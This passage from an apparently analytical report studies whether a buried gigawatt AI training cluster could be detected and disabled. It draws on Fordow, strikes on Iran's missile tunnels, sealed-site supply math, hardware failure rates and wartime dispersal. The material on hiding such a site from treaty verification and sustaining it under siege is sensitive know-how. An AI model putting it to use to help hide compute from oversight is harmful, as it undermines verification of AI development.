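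Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, satellites and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. The rating means the techniques already exist, and it assumes governments are as motivated as the United States was after the September 11 attacks. It doesn't mean the techniques would find a particular bunker.

### Underground and underwater sites

The Chinese company Highlander already runs small data centers on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) ask in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* whether a state could hide a large one there. They consider a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s that draws 150 to 200 MW, up to a fifth of the reference cluster's power.

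They conclude that an underwater site is harder to build unnoticed than an underground one, but also harder to detect once it is running. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them suitable for heavy power cables, and satellites can track them, whereas excavating an underground site uses the same machines and trucks as any mine. On balance, they think a state that wanted to break a treaty would more likely build underground, mainly because technicians could reach the machines. Access matters because large training runs are often interrupted. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during one 54-day run on 16,384 GPUs.

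This comparison is a judgment, since they modeled only the underwater site, and part of the comparison changes at one gigawatt. They calculated that releasing 200 MW into water moving at 0.17 meters per second would warm the surface by 0.3 °C, about as much as natural variation. The same calculation gives 1.5 °C for the one-gigawatt reference cluster.

Satellites have tracked warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant as far as 100 km from its outlet. That plant generates about 5,900 MW and so sheds roughly 12 times as much heat as the cluster. A fjord-cooled gigawatt site might also show up on thermal images, depending on the currents and where the water comes out.

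### How Fordow came to light

Commercial satellites photographed Fordow years before the public learned what it was. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009), an American research group, dated the site's covered tunnel entrances to between 2002 and 2004 and found no sign of renewed work in an image from June 2006. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) used other images to place the start of construction on the enrichment plant between January 2006 and June 2007.

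Images of the Qom site from 2004 and 2005 were on Google Earth, but they didn't show what the tunnels were for. In IPS's *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009), Brannan said that the site then looked like many other tunnel complexes and that the Iranian military had hundreds of them.

The purpose of the early digging is still disputed. Iran said it assigned the tunnel to the enrichment plant only in the second half of 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. The IAEA replied that its images showed construction in 2002 and 2004, and continuously since 2006.

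American specialists were studying Fordow by June 2008, according to Defense Daily's *DTRA Scrutinized Fordow for More Than 16 Years*. In the DTRA briefing, General Caine said they tracked where the building materials came from and every piece of equipment that went in.

On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the United States, Britain and France revealed the site publicly, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). The IAEA (2009) reported that inspectors first entered the site on October 26.

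Public accounts don't establish what first revealed the plant. The New York Times reported in 2023 that a senior Iranian official spying for Britain had disclosed it in 2008. That would fit the wider record of nuclear inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an inspection system designed around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that inspectors rely on tips from national intelligence agencies.

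If the enrichment work began in 2006 or early 2007, the Americans knew about it within about one to two and a half years. Fordow was still unfinished in late 2009, so they knew before it was complete. The reference cluster would take two to three and a half years to build, and a rival that took as long as the Americans did to identify it could find out only after most of that time had passed.

### Tunnels with unknown contents

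An attacker who acts only on evidence of digging may be wrong about what is inside. In 1998 American intelligence officials suspected that a large excavation at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, was for a secret nuclear reactor. North Korea let American inspectors visit in May 1999, and they found a big, empty tunnel complex poorly suited to a reactor.

China's missile tunnels were even harder to assess. Chinese media reported in 2009 that they ran for about 5,000 km. Two years later, a Georgetown University team suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, while most other estimates were in the low hundreds. More pictures of the tunnel entrances could not show which estimate was right. Researchers at Stanford's AI institute, HAI, write that no automatic method can tell from images whether a suspect site is making nuclear weapons.

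A gigawatt cluster should be easier to identify than a missile tunnel, because stored missiles need hardly any power or cooling. But the digging takes 13 to 26 months, and the builders have little reason to install the coolers and transformers that would reveal the site until the digging is nearly finished. Unless an informant or a suspicious chip order gives the site away earlier, a rival might have only about the last year of construction to recognize it and decide whether to attack.

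## Disabling a buried site by striking its entrances and utilities

A rival that finds a buried cluster too deep to destroy can try functional defeat instead. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force Research Laboratory defines this as denying or disrupting the enemy's use of a buried site "for some period of time", if not destroying it outright. The definition sets no minimum duration, so closing a tunnel for two days would count. How much the attacker gains depends on how long repairs take and how soon the next strike comes.

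### How the idea developed

In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombs worked well against bunkers that Iraq had built in open pits and then covered. Other states responded by moving their most important sites into mountains. In *The Threats Go Deep* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1997), Major General Gary Curtin, then head of the Pentagon agency that later became part of DTRA, called the American answer "functional kill". The attacker would shut down one system, such as power, communications or ventilation, to put the site out of action "for a period of time but not forever". Curtin's deputy, George Ullrich, didn't think conventional bombs could collapse a large tunnel complex, but he expected every site to have weak points because "there's no facility that doesn't require some sort of umbilicals".

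By 2000 the Pentagon's science planners thought the term "functional defeat" was too narrow because it drew attention to equipment inside the site. They preferred "full-dimensional" defeat, which includes the outside networks a site depends on (Hart, *Defeating Hard and Deeply Buried Targets in 2035*, 2012). For a training cluster, those networks would include the gas pipeline and the substation at the far end of the power line.

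Congress ordered a study of how to attack buried sites in the defense authorization act for 2001. The Defense and Energy departments submitted their report in October 2001, and two campaign groups made it public on December 19, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Keeps Options Open on Low-Yield Nuclear Weapons* (2002). Bleek's *Report Says U.S. Studying New Nuclear Capabilities* recounts the report's conclusion that the United States would not be able to threaten all buried sites with destruction, especially the deep ones. The public debate then focused on new nuclear weapons.

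Disabling a buried site was the main alternative to destroying it. The Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters* asked in 2005 whether an attacker has to destroy a buried target or only disable it, "and if the latter for how long?" The answer depends on the target. A command post disabled for the first two days of a war may lose most of its value, but an AI project can easily make up two lost days.

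### What has to stay open

Ullrich distinguished missile tunnels, which the launchers have to leave in order to fire, from sites that can close their doors and keep working. An enrichment plant belongs to the second group. So does a training cluster, but it needs far more from the surface:

| | Reference cluster | Enrichment plant | Missile base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 GW, or 5,000 tonnes of diesel a day | 1 to 10 MW, or 5 to 50 tonnes of diesel a day | Very little |
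| Cooling | 24 m³/s of water or 41,000 m³/s of air | 1% of that or less | Very little |
| Vehicles | Occasional, for parts | Occasional, for uranium | Launchers, whenever they fire or reload |
| If every opening closes | Stops within minutes or hours | Could run for days or weeks | Missiles survive but can't leave |

Assuming the same fuel use per megawatt as the cluster, a plant that draws 1 MW could run for a month on 150 tonnes of diesel, which fits in a few tanks. It could release its heat into a modest reservoir. Hart lists air intakes, blast valves, a water chiller and a diesel generator among the critical parts of a typical bunker. A cluster needs the same kinds of equipment in much larger amounts.

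Blocking the vehicle tunnels, which are the most important openings at a missile base, would do the least to stop a training cluster. Training could continue as long as power and cooling still worked, though staff would need another way out and broken parts would pile up. Cutting the data cables would also do little if the whole run is at one site. An attacker who wanted to stop training quickly would therefore target power and cooling, and the owner would need transformers, pipes and radiators for repairs, as well as bulldozers.

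### The strikes on Iran's missile bases

Iran keeps much of its missile force in tunnels inside mountains. *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026) reports that Iran repaired bases near Shiraz and Qom after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. In the war that began on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel bombed tunnel entrances so that launchers could not come out to fire or go back in to reload.

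Striking the entrances to Iran's underground missile bases worked for a while. Israel Hayom's *Satellite images reveal Iran restoring its missile cities* (2026) reports that American intelligence estimated about half of Iran's launchers were still intact after a month, but that many of them may have been stuck underground. Iran dug out entrances during the fighting, although the United States and Israel often struck the digging equipment. Iran kept firing throughout the war, "though at vastly reduced rates", according to GDN Online.

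The effect faded once the bombing stopped in early April. By April 10, crews were clearing an entrance at a base south of Tabriz, Ynetnews reported. At Kangavar, where March strikes had damaged two entrances and the access road, a newly paved road led to freshly dug entrances within weeks, according to The Daily Wire's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding missile bases and infrastructure*.

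L'Orient Today's *Iran has cleared most tunnel entrances at its missile facilities* (2026) summarizes the most complete count, which CNN made from satellite images. About seven weeks after the ceasefire, Iran had reopened 50 of the 69 entrances (72%) that the United States and Israel had struck at 18 bases. At Dezful, four of five were open by May 12. Iran had also filled nearly all the craters in the roads, mostly using bulldozers and dump trucks.

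The count doesn't measure how much of the missile force was usable again. A base with several entrances may need only one open to launch missiles, so more than 72% of the bases could have been working. But clearing a tunnel doesn't replace a launcher destroyed outside it. GDN Online reported that experts believed about 1,000 missiles were still in the tunnels.

American officials described the results very differently. General Caine said after the ceasefire that the United States had struck more than 450 missile storage sites, along with air defenses and drone stores, and that "all of these systems are gone", according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding sites* (2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth was more careful about the tunnels, saying in April that Iran would be digging out its remaining launchers and missiles with no means of replacing them, according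 to Mediaite's *Satellite Imagery Shows Iran’s Speedy Recovery After US Strikes*. He was right about the digging. Fighting resumed in July, and some Israeli officials cited the quick repairs as proof that the bombing campaign had been ineffective.

Iran had restarted underground missile production by September, the South Korean outlet iNews24 reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. But it was producing fewer missiles than before the war and assembling them from stored parts, because bombs had damaged propellant factories and a naval blockade had cut imports. The strikes on suppliers therefore disrupted production for longer than the strikes on entrances, which supports the planners who wanted to consider targets beyond the site itself.

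Iran also kept building at some of the sites that had been hit. *Construction Of Iran’s “Eagle 44” Underground Airbase Hasn’t Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) describes new construction and cleared wreckage at an air base with underground hangars.

### Older cases

NATO had a similar experience in 1999 at Slatina, an air base near Pristina with hangars in a hillside. NATO aircraft bombed the base repeatedly during a 78-day campaign. In June, after Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw from Kosovo, about a dozen MiG-21 fighters came out of the tunnels and flew away. The planes had played almost no part in the war, so NATO may have got what it needed. It's hard to say how much of that was due to the bombing, because the MiG-21 was an old fighter and its pilots had good reason to stay underground anyway.

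Attackers have also overestimated the damage they did to tunnels. James Tegnelia, then head of DTRA, told a Senate panel that inspections of bombed cave complexes in Afghanistan showed less progress than the agency had believed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Facing the Hard Truth*.

### Why Iran buried its own entrances at Isfahan

Diplomats say Iran has stored much of its enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. Michigan Public reported that before the American strikes of June 2025, trucks appeared to be sealing the entrances there and at Fordow. Iran later reopened at least one of the three entrances at Isfahan. An image from November 20 shows an open entrance behind two thick, staggered barriers that would stop a missile from flying straight in, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

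Two months later, Iran started filling the entrances with soil. The institute's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) shows work on the middle and southern entrances in images from January 24 and 29. By February 9, less than three weeks before war broke out, Iran had filled the third as well. L'Orient Today's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions* reports that the institute described all of them as "completely buried". The institute told The Jerusalem Post that the soil would dampen an airstrike and slow a commando raid.

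In June, Ynet reported, citing CNN, that Iran had stepped up its efforts to seal in its enriched uranium. This would make the uranium harder and more dangerous to remove, and would let Iran claim during negotiations that it couldn't reach the material.

Blocking the doors is a cheap and effective defense for stored uranium, which needs no power and hardly any cooling. A cluster's owner could also block the vehicle tunnels when an attack seemed likely, and keep training. But the owner couldn't protect the cooling ducts this way, because filling them would itself stop the cluster.

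### Repair and renewed attack

Suppose each strike stops the site for R days and a new strike comes every T days. As long as R is less than T, the site works for this share of the time:

share = 1 − R ÷ T

If R is equal to or greater than T, crews never finish before the next strike and the site stays shut.

Each strike also destroys the work since the last checkpoint, so a more complete formula is:

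useful share = 1 − (R + L) ÷ T

L is the lost training time, in days. If strikes come at random moments, L averages half the time between checkpoints. The table covers two cases. In the first, attackers cut a power line that crews can repair in three days. In the second, they wreck coolers and transformers, and the owner needs 20 days to install spares. Both repair times are assumptions, and the 20-day repair is possible only with good spares.

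| | Power line | Coolers and transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Repair time, R | 3 days | 20 days |
| Time between strikes, T | 10 days | 30 days |
| Share of time working | 70% | 33% |
| Useful share, checkpoint every half hour | 69.9% | 33.3% |
| Useful share, checkpoint once a day | 65% | 32% |
| Time to complete a 100-day run, checkpoint every half hour | 143 days | 300 days |

Frequent checkpoints make the lost work negligible. Even with one checkpoint a day, the loss is small compared with the repair time, unless repairs are very fast.

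Only the second case delays the training run by more than six months, the threshold in Delaney's forecast, and it requires about ten strikes over 300 days. An attacker who wants the same delay from a single strike has to destroy something the owner can't replace for six months, which is much easier if the owner has no spare transformers.

The formula treats every strike as a complete shutdown. If a strike removes only half the cooling, the cluster can run at about half power during repairs, and output in the second case rises from 33% to about 67% of normal. Repair times also won't stay constant, because crews get faster with practice but run out of parts.

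Striking on a fixed timetable also favors the defender, because an attacker can detect from the gigawatt of heat when the site is running again. A missile base gives off no comparable signal until it fires. If the attacker can strike two days after each restart, the site works for 2 days out of every 5 in the first case (40%) and 2 out of every 22 in the second (9%).

### What the defender can do

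The obvious defense is to build more entrances. *Hard and Deeply Buried Targets*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2005 report, notes that strategic sites under thick rock typically have spare ventilation, power and communications systems. One of its example command posts has two horizontal entrances and a vertical shaft. But the Iranian bases had almost four struck entrances each on average, and having several entrances didn't keep them open during the war. Doubling the number of entrances roughly doubles the strikes an attacker needs, which helps against a rival with few weapons or little time. The entrances should be far apart, preferably on different sides of the mountain, so that one landslide or raid can't close several.

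Some builders dig a spare exit to within a few feet of the surface and place explosives to open the last stretch quickly, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2004). A cluster by a lake could have a spare water intake built the same way, with the last few meters of rock left in place. An attacker can't easily target an opening that doesn't exist yet. The method works only once per tunnel, and the spare intake needs its own pumps and pipes.

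The shape of an entrance also matters. The portals at Pickaxe Mountain have a U-bend, which could stop a missile from flying straight down the tunnel and weaken the shock from an explosion outside, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026). A bend doesn't keep the entrance itself from collapsing, however. Bends work well enough for vehicle tunnels and water pipes but less well for an air-cooled cluster, where every extra 100 pascals of resistance would require about 6 MW more fan power.

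Spare cooling routes protect the cluster better than spare doors, though they don't help if the site loses electricity. Three water intakes, each able to handle half the cooling load, would let the site run at full power after losing one and at half power after losing two. Deep intakes are also harder to find and hit than radiators on a hillside. The routes have to stay separate all the way to the server halls, because a break in a shared pipe can disable more than one intake.

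Air defense lengthens the time between successful strikes. If it stops half of them, T doubles, and the site works 85% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. Halving the repair time has the same effect, because the share of time the site works depends only on the ratio of R to T. Air defenses can run out of interceptors, and they are targets themselves. Caine said American forces hit more than 1,500 air defense targets in Iran in the first five weeks. Air defenses also can't cover a pipeline that runs for hundreds of kilometers.

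Repair crews and spare parts look like the better investment for most sites. Iran reopened its tunnels with ordinary construction machines, and a wealthy state could store such machines inside the mountain with spare transformers, pumps and pipe. Crews who work outside are exposed, as the strikes on Iran's diggers showed, and they may have to wait for a pause in the bombing. That wait does little harm at a missile base, because the missiles will still be there, but a cluster loses a day of training for every day its crews have to stay inside.

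## Running a sealed cluster under siege

An attacker who can't keep the entrances shut could instead cut the roads, the gas pipeline and the grid connection, and wait. The cluster would then run on whatever its owner had stored in the mountain. If it could still take in air and release its heat, it could train for about a month on 150,000 tonnes of diesel. If every opening were closed, it would stop within an hour or two.

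### How long a training run takes

Training a frontier model has typically taken about three months. Epoch AI lists 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. In a separate analysis, it found that frontier training runs had grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and methods.

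The newest figures are well below that limit. alby13 (2026), a blogger, relayed Elon Musk's statement that a model with 10 trillion parameters needs about two months of pretraining, the first stage of training, on Colossus 2. The American company Reflection pretrained its Beam model in 21.9 days, according to Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It then spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Ninety days of stored supplies therefore looks like a reasonable target. If a siege began at a random point in a run, the run would on average be half finished, so 45 days of supplies would often be enough.

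Even a shorter siege could set a developer back significantly. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Running the cluster at full power for six weeks takes 210,000 tonnes of diesel.

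### What the cluster uses up

The table assumes full power, 500,000 GPUs and 500 people inside. The fuel and cooling figures use the daily rates calculated earlier. The estimates for parts and people are explained below.

| Supply | 1 day | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 5,000 t | 150,000 t | 450,000 t |
| Lubricating oil for the engines | 12 t | 360 t | 1,100 t |
| Water, if cooling towers evaporate it | 36,000 t | 1.1 million t | 3.2 million t |
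| Stored cold water, if no heat leaves the site | 690,000 m³ | 21 million m³ | 62 million m³ |
| Replacement GPU trays | 80 | 2,500 | 7,400 |
| Replacement network links | 29 | 860 | 2,600 |
| Replacement power supplies | 9 | 270 | 820 |
| Replacement pumps | Under 1 | 14 | 41 |
| Food | 1 t | 30 t | 90 t |
| Water for drinking and washing | 125 t | 3,800 t | 11,000 t |

A ninety-day supply of diesel would take up about 540,000 cubic meters, half the volume of the cluster's own halls. Engineers have already built oil caverns at Jurong that hold nearly three times as much. Stored diesel slowly degrades, so the owner would have to treat the fuel or replace it every year or so.

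Storing the cooling water is much less practical. Holding 90 days of water for the cooling towers would take more than three times as much excavation as the cluster itself, and storing enough cold to absorb 90 days of heat would take about 60 times as much. A cluster meant to outlast a siege therefore has to release its heat into the sea, a lake, a river or the air.

### Which supply runs out first

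Suppose the owner has stored 30 days of diesel, 90 days of food and parts, and 100,000 tonnes of water. The next table includes the heat from power generation, which the cooling system would also have to remove. Underground diesel engines would add 0.75 GW of heat, and a reactor would add 2 GW.

| Power | Where the heat goes | First to run out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | Fjord, lake or dry coolers | Diesel | 30 days |
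| Diesel | Cooling towers on stored water | Water | 38 hours |
| Diesel | Stored cold water | Cold water | 2 hours |
| Hydropower | The same river | Food and parts | 90 days |
| Reactor | Sea or river | Food and parts | 90 days |
| Reactor | Cooling towers on stored water | Water | 22 hours |
| Reactor | Stored cold water | Cold water | 70 minutes |
| Batteries (1,000 MWh) | Stored cold water | Batteries | 2 hours at half power |

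Diesel engines can't run for long in a closed mountain. Burning 5,000 tonnes of diesel takes about 17,000 tonnes of oxygen, and a million cubic meters of air holds about 280 tonnes. At full power, the engines would use up the oxygen in the halls in less than half an hour. A site that closes every opening therefore has to run on batteries or a reactor.

A besieger would probably cut the data cables too. Pretraining could continue using data stored at the cluster, where Reflection copied its training data before using it. Reinforcement learning would be harder to isolate. To train Beam, Reflection ran disposable test environments on more than 20 other clusters, spread over two cloud companies and four regions. A besieged owner would need enough ordinary processors inside the mountain to run these environments.

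### How often the hardware fails

Large training runs stop many times a day because something breaks. The historical baseline is Meta's Llama 3 run from 2024. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give two newer rates from Meta. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a South Korean cluster of Nvidia B200 chips, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* covers the newer GB300. Dividing the interruptions by the number of GPUs and scaling to a full year makes them roughly comparable:

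| Run | GPUs | Interruptions | Per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 0.17 |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 0.10 |
| Meta, larger cluster | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 0.29 |
| South Korean B200 cluster | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 0.22 |
| Beam, pretraining | 6,144 | 103 in 20.2 days | 0.30 |

The second row assumes eight GPUs per server. The operators also counted different things, so small differences mean little, but newer chips don't appear to be more reliable, which may be partly because they are new. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 2,048 new B300 chips, for which the company expected more failures than usual and kept spare machines ready. A siege would probably use up parts fastest if it began just after a refit.

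At Beam's rate, the reference cluster would have about 410 interruptions a day, or one every three and a half minutes. This would be a serious problem for a single run using every chip, because in ordinary synchronous training one failure stops all the GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting 100,000 GPUs took 10 minutes out of every 18, leaving only 44% of the time for training. Their method restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the fault, which cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the productive share to 80%. At five times the size, failures would be so frequent that even 3-minute stalls would take up most of the time, so the owner would do better to run several smaller jobs.

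During a siege, this lost time also wastes fuel. Beam's pretraining run spent 77% of its time on steps that the company kept, and 92% after a set of fixes. On 30 days of diesel, that increase would add four to five days of useful training, or somewhat less because waiting chips draw less power.

### Spare parts for 90 days

Most interruptions don't require a new part. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes 128 second-hand GPUs that had 58 incidents in a year. A restart fixed 50 of them, and the other eight needed new hardware, which is about 6% per GPU per year. IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, many of which needed the vendor to make the repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If IBM counted servers with eight GPUs each, that is 3 to 7.5% per GPU per year. Taking 6%:

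500,000 GPUs × 0.06 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 7,400 failures

Crews would normally swap a whole tray, which holds four GPUs, so the cluster would need about 7,400 trays, or 6% of its total.

The owner may already have the spare trays. Reflection used only 16 of the 18 trays in each rack for its main work and kept the other two on less important work, ready to take over. Across 6,900 racks, that makes 13,800 spare trays. They would last well beyond 90 days at a 6% failure rate. If half of Beam's interruptions had required a new tray, the rate would be 15% and the spares would last about 67 days.

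The failures wouldn't be spread evenly. At 6%, about one rack in eleven would have more than two broken trays after 90 days even if failures were random, so technicians would have to move trays between racks. In practice, a few bad machines cause much of the disruption. At the South Korean cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job.

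The number of spare optical links needed is much less certain. Half a million GPUs need about 1.5 million links, assuming the network has three layers with one link per GPU in each. Alibaba reported that 0.057% of the links between its servers and switches failed per month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, about 2,600 links would fail in 90 days, which is the figure in the table. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that assumes links last five years on average. That would mean about 74,000 failures over the same period. Alibaba's rate is the better guide because it comes from a working network. But the transceivers for 74,000 links would weigh only about 20 tonnes, so an owner could easily store enough for the higher estimate.

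Network cards fail less often. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports a rate of 0.2 to 0.9 per 1,000 machines a month for Meta's own cards, excluding known software faults. With four cards per tray, the cluster would lose roughly 300 to 1,350 cards in 90 days. Removing and reinserting a card fixed 39 to 63% of the problems, depending on the type.

Good failure data for pumps and power supplies is hard to find, so the table uses assumed annual failure rates of 1% for about 330,000 power supplies and 10% for about 1,700 pumps. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted on 32,000 GPUs. A failed pump can still stop a whole row of racks, so the owner should keep spares nearby.

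### The people inside

Microsoft expects its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to employ about 500 people, and about 800 once a second data center there is finished. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes four or five employees working normal weeks, but only two on 12-hour shifts without days off. During a siege, about 220 people could therefore do the work of 500. A self-contained site also needs engine mechanics, guards, firefighters, doctors and cooks, so 500 is a reasonable estimate of its total staff.

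About 70 technicians on 12-hour shifts could handle the hands-on work if each of the 410 daily interruptions took two of them an hour. Teague and colleagues list jobs that must be done on site, such as reseating transceivers, cleaning optical connectors and swapping failed links. Finding a coolant leak or servicing an engine also requires someone there. Engineers elsewhere could supervise the training run as long as one data cable survived. If none did, some engineers would have to be inside too, because some faults are hard to diagnose. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days.

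People need far less air than engines do. With every opening closed, 500 people would take about 20 days to raise the carbon dioxide in a million cubic meters of air to 0.5%, a common workplace limit. Chemical scrubbers or a small filtered intake would keep it below that level indefinitely. Living quarters at 10 square meters per person would take up about 5% of the cluster's floor space.

Fire is the greater danger because nobody can simply walk out. Roughton's *Beyond the Blast Doors* describes how firefighters at Cheyenne Mountain have to tell people which way is safe and depend on engineers to steer the smoke.

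### Robots and AI agents

Software already handles most failures without help. Reflection's system recovered automatically from 89 of the 99 failures in Beam's reinforcement learning. When engineers at Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 faults, a diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. AI agents can also do much of the programming and log reading that follows, provided the site has spare chips to run them.

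Robots are still far from replacing a data center's maintenance crew. The South Korean company Naver uses them to carry servers around a data center, other operators send robot dogs on patrol, and Microsoft researchers have built a prototype that unplugs and cleans optical transceivers.

Another approach is to run the halls without people and accept the hardware losses. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed for two years. Teague and colleagues report that fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the dry nitrogen in the capsule and the absence of people bumping into things. An owner could fill the halls with nitrogen too, but technicians would then need breathing equipment. Natick's servers also had no GPUs, and a less corrosive atmosphere doesn't prevent optical failures the way it prevents chip failures.

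### Running a tenth of the chips

Cutting the chips' power use to a tenth makes fuel and cooling water last almost ten times as long. If pumps, lights, ventilation and living quarters draw a constant 20 MW, the site would use 118 MW instead of 1 GW. A 30-day supply of diesel at full load would then last about 250 days.

Running a tenth of the cluster yields about the same amount of training per tonne of diesel, and a run that needed the whole cluster for 90 days would take 900. Reduced operation is useful for runs that fit on fewer chips, as today's do. According to Poleg's chart, the largest run so far drew just over 100 MW, roughly the power that the 50,000 or so GPUs in a tenth of the cluster would use. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 support that chip count, with about 110,000 GB200 processors on about 210 MW, or about 52,000 per 100 MW. Reflection used only about 10,500 GPUs for Beam's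 reinforcement learning. An owner who trained one model on a tenth of the cluster could keep going for eight months, with the other 450,000 GPUs as spares.

If the run needs every chip, slowing all of them down works better than switching most of them off. Suppose each chip does two thirds of its normal work at half power. Diesel that would last 30 days at full power would then last 60 days and provide as much training as 40 days at full speed.

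### Cheyenne Mountain and nuclear submarines

Cheyenne Mountain is designed for this kind of siege. *The Secret World of NORAD* (Behar, 2018) reports that 350 to 500 people work there on a given day and that the base stocks cots and military rations. The deputy director told Behar, "We have everything we need for the duration of a war". In 1998 Route Fifty described the stores more modestly, as food and water for hundreds of people for more than a month. When the blast doors close, the base relies on its own guards, engineers and fire department, according to Chavana's *Airmen operate America's fortress*.

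Behar writes that Cheyenne's power would last for months. The C&E Museum's *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous* lists a tank holding about 500,000 gallons of diesel (1,600 tonnes) and six generators of 1,750 kW each. At full output, the generators would empty the tank in about 30 days, so the fuel would last for months only if they ran well below capacity. The reference cluster would burn the same fuel in under eight hours.

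Water is easier because a spring inside the mountain supplies up to 140,000 gallons (530 tonnes) a day. Behar calculates that the 6 million gallons in storage would last 250 people for a year, but Wikipedia's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* says three quarters of that serves as a heat sink. The rest would last them about three months without the spring. The cluster's cooling towers would need nearly 70 times the spring's maximum flow.

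A nuclear submarine can stay hidden for months without deliveries. An American Virginia-class boat carries enough reactor fuel for its whole service life of about 33 years, and makes oxygen and fresh water from seawater. Its crew of roughly 130 usually runs out of food first, after about 90 days. In the table above, food also runs out first for a cluster with a reactor and seawater cooling. But the cluster and its reactor would produce 3 GW of heat, compared with perhaps 200 MW for the submarine's reactor, by outside estimates. Unlike the submarine, the cluster also couldn't move its water intakes if an attacker found them.

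## Underground and dispersed factories under bombing

During the Second World War, Germany, Britain and Japan tried to protect arms production from bombers by scattering factories or moving them underground. The main record of the results in Germany and Japan comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a team of about 1,150 civilians and soldiers who followed the armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants and cities, and questioned surviving officials. Its *Summary Report* (1945) gives a skeptical assessment of underground factories, although the best of them worked fairly well.

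### Scattering the aircraft industry

In 1942, the German Air Ministry finished a plan to disperse the whole aircraft industry, but the High Command disliked it because it was defensive, and the companies thought dispersal would be costly. Daimler-Benz, which made aircraft engines, was very reluctant to disperse until bombers hit its Mannheim plant in April 1943, according to *Economics of Nazi Tunnels* (Shepherd, 2010). The general order to disperse came only in February 1944. In the last week of that month, American bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants deep inside Germany, with fighters escorting them all the way.

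Albert Speer's armaments ministry took over production and created a Fighter Staff to reorganize it. The staff's chief planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and about 300 of these existed when the war ended, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). Engine makers spread from 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August 1944.

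Germany accepted more aircraft despite the bombing, rising from 15,596 in 1942 to 39,807 in 1944, with more in March 1944 than in January. Most plants had been running only one shift, so they had a lot of spare capacity, and an expansion begun the year before was just starting to raise output. Machine tools also survived bombs much better than the buildings around them. But output grew less by weight than by number, because Germany was building more small fighters.

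The Survey estimates that bombing still reduced German production by about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany reported building 53,000. It attributes about half the loss to destroyed plants and the other half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. On these figures, dispersal reduced potential output by about an eighth. The Survey also estimates that the industry would have lost at least as much if it had not dispersed. Both estimates depend on guessing how many aircraft Germany would have built without the bombing.

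One industry official estimated that dispersed production needed 20% more indirect workers, such as drivers, inspectors and people who tracked down missing parts. Experienced managers were scarce, and each new plant needed its own tools and jigs (the frames that hold parts in place during assembly). Quality fell slightly, and changing a design at hundreds of sites became nearly impossible.

Dispersal hid the industry well. Allied intelligence estimated that Germany would build 22,440 aircraft in 1944, little more than half the true number. Messerschmitt assembled parts of its Me 262 jet in wooden sheds under trees, and the Allies never found the exact location of any of these factories.

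The scattered plants depended on railways to bring their parts together. The German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in a week in August 1944. After heavy attacks on rail yards and bridges, weekly loadings fell to 550,000 in late December and 214,000 in early March 1945. Airframe plants that were hard for bombers to find ran out of engines and parts.

### Moving production underground

Hitler wanted underground factories as early as 1943, but intensive work began only in 1944. Speer had doubts, writing that bombers could not "be combated with concrete", as Shepherd quotes him, and wanted to spend the resources on fighters instead. The SS, which ran the concentration camps, managed at least 25 of the projects. Progress varied a great deal:

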